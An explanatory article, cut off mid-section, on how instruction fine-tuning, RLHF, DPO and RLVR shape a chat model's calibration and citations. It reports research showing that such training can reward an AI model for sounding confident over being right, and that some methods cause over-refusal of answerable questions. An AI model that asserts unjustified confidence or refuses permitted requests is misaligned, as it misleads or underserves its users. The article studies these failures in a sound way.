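# Training language models to give calibrated, well-sourced answers: what instruction fine-tuning and RLHF teach, and when they reward sounding confident instead

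## What calibrated and well-sourced answers are, and how chat models are trained

A chat model is a language model that, after initial training on a large body of text, is trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Many people use chat models to look things up, so they need correct answers and some sign of how far to trust them. Two such signs are the confidence an answer expresses and the sources it cites. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A citation is supported when its source states or implies the claim beside it. The further training can make both signs more or less reliable, because it rewards some answers over others, and whoever gives the rewards may not have checked the answers.

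### One question, four answers

In which city did the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo die? The answer is Freiburg, in 1953. Berlin was his birthplace and he took his degree there, so a model could easily mix up the two cities. Here are four replies it might give:

- "Zermelo died in Freiburg."
- "Zermelo died in Berlin."
- "I think Zermelo died in Berlin, but I'm not certain."
- "Zermelo died in Berlin," with a link to a page about his student years at the University of Berlin.

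A statement is truthful if it matches the world, so only "Freiburg" is truthful. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one that mostly avoids false statements. The definition disregards why the system made a statement and almost never requires it to speak. Since nobody knows every truth, the paper proposes a working standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. Zermelo's place of death is in ordinary reference works, so a flat "Berlin" from a system that can consult them would probably count as negligent.

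A statement is honest if it matches what the system believes. In a call for research proposals, Evans uses a flat-Earth example to separate honesty from truthfulness. A system that believes the Earth is flat is honest but untruthful if it says so, and truthful but dishonest if it says "round" to do well on a science quiz. The plain "Berlin" could therefore be an honest reply. Honesty is hard to use as a standard because it is unclear what a language model believes. Evans asks whether a model "knows" that the answer to a question is yes if it can predict that a scientist would say yes and a layperson no. Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues prefer to test truthfulness, which an outsider can check against the world. They also argue that testing honesty alone leaves a loophole, because a system rewarded for both honesty and a convenient falsehood can satisfy both by coming to believe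 the falsehood.

Calibration is a matter of degree, and it is a property of many answers taken together, so it can't be judged from a single reply. The hedged answer "Berlin" is wrong, but if the model's replies that begin with "I think", including this one, are right about as often as readers take those words to imply, the wording is calibrated. Evans and colleagues list calibration as part of what they call broad truthfulness, along with clarity and not using true statements to mislead. They consider broad truthfulness too vague for a precise standard, but their narrow notion of truthfulness includes some of it. In some contexts, they write, a claim that is more than 50% likely to be true could still be unacceptable if its phrasing suggested much more confidence than it deserved.

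A hedge is wording that lowers the certainty of a claim. If a model puts "I think" in front of every answer, readers can't use the hedge to tell right answers from wrong ones. To be useful, a hedge has to appear more often on wrong answers. This requires discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can be calibrated without having any discrimination.

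The reply with the link is the most likely of the four to mislead, because a reader who does not open the link will take it for the best-documented answer. A citation can also fail to support a true claim, as it would if the reply said "Freiburg" and linked to the page on Zermelo's student years. If the reply said "Berlin" and linked to a careless biography that made the same mistake, the citation would support a false claim. Good sourcing therefore requires a source that is reliable and supports the claim, but the usual test of support does not check reliability.

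### From text predictor to chat model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model on a very large collection of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the token that actually came next. It does not reward truth as such, and text from the web contains many misconceptions that a good predictor has to be able to reproduce. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers.

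The best-known description of what comes next is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a chat-style version of its model GPT-3. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and trained the model in three steps.

The first step was instruction fine-tuning, or SFT (supervised fine-tuning). Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model trained on them. Like pretraining, SFT trains the model to raise the probability of the next token, but on text that somebody wrote as a good answer. The model learns the tone of these answers as well as their content. If a contractor looks up Zermelo and writes "Freiburg" without hedging, training pushes the model towards an unhedged answer too, regardless of what it had learned about Zermelo beforehand.

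In the second step the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. Judgements of this kind are often easier to collect than written demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues note. They are only comparisons, however, and optimisation needs a number for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, and which Zermelo himself had already studied in the 1920s. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

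$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices the same. This means that no fixed point on the scale stands for "true". If a labeller compares two versions of the wrong answer about Zermelo, one stated flatly and one hedged, one of them still wins.

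The reward model learns these scores. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number, and its training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one passed over. It earns credit for scoring the labeller's choice higher. Whether the choice was correct enters only through the labeller's own knowledge and care.

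The third step optimises the chat model against the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, the aim is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

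$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalises the model for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reward model to optimisation, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

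Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the objective above: the model that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer and is too expensive to estimate in practice. Solving for the reward gives

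$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the language model alone:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

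Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is largest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF with PPO. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes the DPO objective as the foundation of modern preference methods. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), the two methods are equivalent only under an implicit assumption that can fail. Both are limited in teaching calibration and sourcing because the labels are their only evidence of what a good answer is.

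Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a check against a known solution. It suits mathematics and other questions that have such solutions, and developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. This rewards correctness directly but ignores confidence. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing never has a lower expected reward than abstaining. Developers can also apply RLVR after other training stages. Tulu 3, an open family of models tested in *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

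InstructGPT shows that such training can improve truthfulness without anyone asking for calibration. Ouyang and colleagues found that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what the input contains, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT still invented facts and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Counting true answers detects the overconfidence in invented facts but not the underconfidence in hedging on simple questions.

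### Scoring confidence and citations

To score confidence an evaluator needs, for each answer $i$, a confidence $q_i$ between 0 and 1 and a label $a_i$ that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

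$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - a_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

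Suppose a model answers ten questions, with 90% confidence on five and 60% on the other five, and gets three right in each group. The 60% bin is exactly calibrated. In the 90% bin, accuracy is 0.3 below confidence, and since that bin holds half the answers, ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 2.85, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.285.

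Now suppose the model assigns 60% confidence to all ten answers. Six of the ten are right, so ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score improves to 0.24. But ten identical numbers don't help a user decide which answers to trust. A model that could separate its stronger answers from its weaker ones might instead assign 80% to five answers, four of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of them right.

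| Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 3 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 and 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The last two rows have the same ECE but different Brier scores, because the Brier score falls with better discrimination as well as with better calibration. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and this property allowed Damani and colleagues to build a training reward from it. The pattern in the middle row also occurs in practice. Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and measured its confidence in several ways. A simple classifier on the model's internal state was fairly well calibrated,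 with an ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC of 0.55 was little better than chance. The average probability of the answer's tokens ranked the answers tolerably well (AUROC 0.72) but was far too high throughout (ECE 0.36).

Citations also need two measures. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the claims beside them. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a citation supporting them. For example, a model might write in a short biography of Zermelo that he came from Berlin, studied at its university, worked at the University of Zürich and died in Freiburg. It links a source to every claim except the one about Zürich, but the link for Freiburg leads to the page on his student years, which doesn't support the claim. Two of the three links support their claims, so precision is 67%, and two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. The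 model could raise precision to 100% by citing only the claim about his birthplace, but recall would fall to 25%. Adding links everywhere can raise recall, but irrelevant links lower precision. Neither measure checks whether the source is accurate, so a link to the careless biography that places Zermelo's death in Berlin would count as full support for that claim.

### Four places to read a model's confidence

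The formulas assume that each answer comes with a confidence value. There are at least four ways to get that value from a chat model, and they often give different results.

Language models generate text from token probabilities, and an evaluator with access to them can score an answer by multiplying or averaging the probabilities of its tokens. But this score measures how likely a particular wording is, while the reader cares how likely the claim is to be true. "Freiburg", "Freiburg im Breisgau" and "He died in Freiburg" make the same claim and divide its probability among them. Evans gives the example of a forecast, where the probability of rain next week differs from the probability that the sentence "Next week it will rain" appears. *I-CALM* (2026) adds that such scores depend on the rule for combining tokens, and that phrasing and length can distort them. Reasoning models have usually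 settled on an answer in their chain of thought before they write the final one, and Damani and colleagues give this as the reason the answer's tokens had such high probabilities in their test.

The text that precedes an answer also changes its token score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each model's answers fixed and measured their token probabilities in different contexts, using five open models and four question-answering datasets. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers and asked for a confidence. The ranking of the answers changed too, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence, which stayed fixed, had an AUROC of 0.702, so it did better than token probability in the first context and worse in the second. When a study reports that one of the two measures is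 better calibrated or more discriminating, the finding may depend heavily on the text that preceded the answers when token probabilities were measured.

A stated confidence, such as "90%", is text the model generates, and the model learned in training when to write such numbers. It is the easiest measure of confidence to obtain because it requires no access to the model's internals. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested how well it predicts whether an answer is right and whether the model will stand by it. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told what would follow. It then saw its own answer and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". In four non-reasoning models, on two multiple-choice benchmarks, stated confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong,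 with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. It predicted the later choice to commit or abstain clearly better, by a median margin of 0.13 when models chose from ten labelled levels and 0.20 when they gave a number from 0 to 100. Token probabilities, after a correction on separate questions, reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness and predicted the later choice hardly any better than that.

That pattern could arise if a model abstains whenever its stated confidence falls below some threshold. Stated confidence would then predict abstention very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention, but its relation to correctness fell to near chance. This test uses token probabilities as a proxy for the model's evidence about the answer. That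 seems reasonable for the multiple-choice tests, where the answer was a single option letter, but the proxy would be weaker in free text, where many strings can express the same claim. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that stated confidence and token probabilities were only loosely related, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4, and that each helped to predict abstention after controlling for the other.

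Most users see a model's confidence only in its wording. Liu and colleagues compared wording with a measure of internal uncertainty for 16 models on 10 datasets. A second language model rated how decisive each claim in an answer sounded, from 0 to 1. To estimate how sure the answering model was, they drew 20 more answers to the same question and counted how many agreed with the claim. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and estimated confidence, with all levels of confidence weighted equally, so a model that asserts everything flatly would score 0.5. With no instruction to express uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and their answers were often close to fully decisive even where the repeated samples disagreed. The best prompts asking for uncertainty on each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The decisiveness ratings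 correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, which is good enough for averages like these but rather imprecise for any single answer. The models included GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded.

Liu and colleagues use "faithful calibration" for the match between a model's wording and its internal uncertainty. Ordinary calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Faithful calibration is related to honesty, and ordinary calibration to truthfulness. A model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Zermelo twenty times out of twenty, without hedging, is faithfully calibrated even though the answer is wrong. Making a model's confidence match the facts is therefore a separate task from making its wording match its uncertainty.

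Abstention is the coarsest measure of a model's confidence, because the model either answers or doesn't. It depends as much on the threshold for answering as on the model's uncertainty. The four models in Kumaran's study withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, although their accuracy ranged only from 29% to 49%. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect accurate uncertainty estimates or just a high threshold for answering. To tell which, an evaluator has to check whether the withheld answers would have been wrong.

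Part of the disagreement among the four readings comes from what training rewards. A labeller comparing two answers sees expressions such as "I think", "90%" or "I don't know", but not token probabilities. Preference training therefore acts on visible signs of confidence, including citations, whose links a labeller may or may not open. Researchers disagree about what such training can teach. Some argue that it can teach calibrated and well-sourced answers, because a model learns from its examples and rewards, and developers can choose ones that favour accurate confidence and supporting sources. Others argue that it tends to teach models to sound confident, because the judges and checks behind the reward assess how an answer reads, or at best whether it is right, and seldom whether its confidence was justified.

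## Choosing the example answers for instruction fine-tuning

The writer of an example answer, usually a contractor or a stronger model, may use facts that the model in training hasn't learned. For example, a contractor might look up where Zermelo died and write "Freiburg". If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the example trains it to answer from what it has learned. If it didn't, the example doesn't show where the answer came from, because the text leaves out the contractor's search. The model can still learn to answer questions about a place of death by flatly stating the name of a city.

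### The argument that correct examples teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in a talk at UC Berkeley on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News published as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder reports that he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. Pretraining has already supplied the genre of *Star Wars*, "sci-fi", so an example that asks for it only teaches the model to output a fact it has. But if "Solo" is missing from the graph, an example that asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact.

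Schulman also described the opposite fault, where training leads a model to withhold what it does know. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and shows how both faults arise when a developer trains one model on another's answers. The student learns to make up answers to questions that only the teacher could answer, and to abstain on questions that only the student could answer. Leo Gao had made a similar point in 2021 in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, arguing that a model becomes overconfident when the demonstrator knows more than it does and underconfident when the demonstrator knows less.

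Goldberg considers it harmless if a model trained on an unfamiliar fact only memorises that one answer. But developers want fine-tuning to generalise, and a model that generalises from such examples learns to produce plausible answers. He concludes that supervised training alone cannot make a model truthful, because developers don't know which facts it has already learned, and that reinforcement learning is necessary because made-up answers usually score badly there. Schulman gave supervised fine-tuning a larger role, saying its examples could show the model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, and reinforcement learning could then teach it when to do so.

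One reader of Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT's SFT models made up less information than both the base models and the versions with RLHF, though another replied that the advantage over RLHF held only at the largest size. A second objection was that fine-tuning usually updates the whole network, so the model could simply learn the new fact. Comparing SFT models with base models doesn't settle the question, because SFT changes many things at once. A better test keeps the training the same and varies only whether the model already knew the facts in the examples.

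### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran this test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and sorted them into known and unknown by sampling the model's answers before fine-tuning. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

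The harm depended on how long training lasted. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped at the best score on a separate development set, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples made almost no difference. By then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and with a half-unknown training set its test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. A linear formula fitted the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

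$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than learning to answer with a known one raised it. On question types absent from training, the effects shrank to 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones. Learning unknown locations could therefore make a model worse at saying who founded a company, and Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a habit of giving ungrounded answers.

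Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known well. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

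Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of guessing causes this drop. They taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were new to the model, so if learning unknown answers taught it to guess in general, both should have reduced its accuracy by similar amounts. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, but by no more than 4 when they had random identifiers. Partly scrambled names fell in between, and accuracy dropped further when the model's internal representations of the new names were more similar to those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones, so a model that has learned to place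 Bergadena in Greece may put Milan there too. In a related study summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Self-distillation can reduce interference. The developer briefly trains the model on known facts, saves a copy, and then continues training with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a more typical instruction dataset, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

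These experiments explain well why a model loses facts it once had, but they provide less evidence about Schulman's argument, which mainly concerns questions the model could never answer. The random identifiers are also an imperfect control, because a model might learn to guess only about names that resemble those in its training examples.

### The default answer to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what models do with questions beyond their knowledge. They start from the training loss. When a model has no useful associations for a group of training questions, it can still lower its loss by learning a single distribution of answers that does best across the whole group:

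$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer or the reward for example $i$, and $L$ is the loss. In SFT this distribution is the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on the same mix when it met an unfamiliar question after training.

They tested this with Llama 2 7B on four-option questions from the MMLU benchmark. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. In another, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but half the unfamiliar ones had the answer B and half had C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached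 an even split between B and C, whatever the correct answer was.

A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, to compare three sets of training answers. When trained on the correct answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the answer to unfamiliar training questions was "I don't know", it increasingly gave that reply instead. The third set had the same number of "I don't know" answers but assigned them to random questions, and the model trained on it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. A developer who adds "I don't know" answers without checking what the model knows will therefore teach it to give that reply without teaching it when to do so. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar examples had the same influence in reinforcement learning, where the reward for abstaining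 determined whether the model guessed.

These results support Schulman's argument more directly than the loss of old facts does. But they come from models fine-tuned for one kind of task. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than the many that are partly familiar.

### Sampling a model to find out what it knows

Goldberg's case against purely supervised training rests on developers not knowing what a model knows. They can estimate it by asking the model the same question repeatedly before fine-tuning and counting the answers that match a reference. Suppose a developer asks a base model three questions about Zermelo, ten times each. The developer counts a fact as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, and can then build training examples in any of these ways:

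| Question | Right out of ten | Drop unknown facts | Relabel unknown facts | Attach confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was his birthplace? | 10 | "Berlin" | "Berlin" | "Berlin, 100% confident" |
| Which university made him a professor in 1910? | 4 | "Zürich" | "Zürich" | "Zürich, 40% confident" |
| In which city did he die? | 0 | no example | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

Which questions count as unknown depends heavily on the cutoff. If the developer required at least five right answers, the second question would also be unknown. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model is right. If a model gets a fact right 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that all ten answers are wrong. An estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

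Gekhman and colleagues sampled more heavily, using ten prompts per question, each with four different worked examples. From each prompt they drew the most likely answer and 16 random ones, for a total of 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in all. They labelled a fact unknown only if every answer was wrong, as happened for 36% of the questions. The label was fairly reliable, since fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. With fewer than ten prompts, they wrongly labelled more facts unknown.

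### Dropping, relabelling or adding a confidence

Dropping unknown facts is the simplest choice. In the experiments on PaLM 2-S, it removed most of the harm from long training and barely lowered scores when training stopped early. Dropping everything except the best-known facts worked less well. A model trained only on facts it had always answered correctly scored 40.5% on the test questions, while one trained on facts it had sometimes answered correctly scored 43.6%. Training on the less certain examples seems to have taught the model to retrieve facts it recalls unreliably. Dropping unknown facts also leaves no examples of what to do when the model doesn't know.

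Relabelling produces training examples in which the model expresses doubt or admits ignorance. R-Tuning, proposed by Hanning Zhang and colleagues in 2023, checks the model's own answers against the references and trains it to express doubt about the questions it missed. *Alignment for Honesty*, by Yuqing Yang and colleagues in the same year, draws ten answers per question and substitutes an admission of ignorance when too few are right. Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling on their half-unknown training set. The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained without relabelling answered all of them and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. Relabelling also stopped the decline from long training: accuracy on the answered questions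 was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Stating a confidence with each answer leaves more of that decision to the reader. This approach goes back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer arithmetic questions and state how confident it was. The confidence in each training example was the model's own accuracy on questions of the same type. If GPT-3 got 40% of a type right, every example of that type was labelled 40%, including those it had answered correctly. Some versions of *Alignment for Honesty* instead take the confidence from the ten answers to each question. Both methods require reference answers, and the stated confidence is only as good as the sample or grouping used to calculate it.

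### Long answers

A long answer can mix facts a model knows with facts it doesn't, so a single label for the whole answer is too coarse. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, label each claim separately. A second language model splits the example answer into claims and writes five questions about each, and the base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions draw an answer that implies it and no more than two draw one that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

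Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a set of crowd-written conversations, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They asked it for biographies of 500 people. The person's Wikipedia article supported 36.0% of the checkable claims after ordinary SFT and 56.2% after SFT on the rewritten examples. An earlier method, FLAME, has the base model write the example answers. It brought no improvement, probably because those answers contained false claims.

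To isolate the cause, they also built three training sets that differed only in which factual claims the answers kept. Each set used the same prompts and had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, but the model refused often only when the other examples contained no unknown claims. Kang and colleagues similarly found for short answers that examples asserting unknown facts weaken the effect of refusals on the model's default response. Removing only half of the unknown claims may therefore help little. However, this result comes from one model and one dataset, and the answers in the three sets also differed somewhat in length.

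Kang and colleagues used another method for long answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Checking every answer during training was too slow, so they used a reward model to predict each answer's total reward. Such a model also has a default for unfamiliar material. If its training data include true but unfamiliar facts with high scores, it will give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, and reinforcement learning will then train the chat model to make more of them.

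To solve this, Kang and colleagues trained the reward model on answers that Llama 2 itself had written, scored by an automatic fact-checker. Llama 2 is usually wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so a reward model built on it is trained on mostly low scores for material it doesn't know, and learns to give such material low scores by default. They call this a conservative reward model. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, and it greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects. The chat model trained with the conservative reward model stated far fewer false facts than the one trained with the GPT-3.5 version, and about as many true ones. It also stated fewer false facts than the model with SFT alone, with no loss of true ones, partly because it left out doubtful details. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a fictional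 town and the lead actresses, while the retrained model wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

### Over-refusal, stale labels and new subjects

The rewritten examples of Becker and colleagues also made their model refuse too much. It refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT, and the number of supported claims in its answers fell from 5,061 to 2,561. FActScore, a common score, rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but in this test it counts each refusal as a perfectly supported answer. Most of the refused biographies were of people the ordinary model had made things up about. But in another test, which mixed answerable questions with an equal number about things that don't exist, the rewritten examples raised refusals of the unanswerable questions from 51% to 79%, and the reported precision implies that refusals of the answerable ones also rose,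 from about 24% to 47%. The model also refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing that didn't require factual knowledge.

The labels can also go out of date, because they describe one model at one moment. Fine-tuning itself can make them wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S for 50 passes on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on the questions it had always answered correctly before training fell to 55.8%. If a developer reuses a dataset full of "I don't know" answers for a larger model that knows more, the dataset teaches that model to say it doesn't know things it does know, the reverse fault that Schulman described. Sampling the new model again avoids this but requires repeating the whole labelling procedure. Becker and colleagues consider their own version of the procedure too expensive for large instruction datasets, and they did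 not test whether its benefits survive later preference training.

Evidence on transfer to new subjects is more encouraging, though limited. Zhang and colleagues reported that the refusal behaviour taught by R-Tuning carried over to datasets outside its training. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, and its stated confidence remained moderately calibrated on multiplication, division and questions with several correct answers. Arithmetic is a favourable case, because the form of a question reveals much about its difficulty. Two questions about where a mathematician died look alike even if the model can answer only one correctly. A model can give useful confidence estimates on such questions only if it has some internal signal of which ones it can answer.

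## Collecting preferences and training the reward model: what gets rewarded

After instruction fine-tuning, raters compare the model's answers. Suppose a rater is choosing between "Zermelo died in Berlin" and "I think Zermelo died in Berlin, but I'm not certain". Both are wrong, but the hedged reply is better because it gives the reader a reason to check. A rater who doesn't know where Zermelo died may pick the plain reply because it sounds better informed. If many raters do so, the reward model learns to score wrong answers higher when they aren't hedged, and the chat model learns to leave the hedge out.

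### How raters judge hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that raters penalised hedges but did not favour emphatic certainty. In four preference datasets, hedges were more common in rejected answers (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). Emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones, and hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones.

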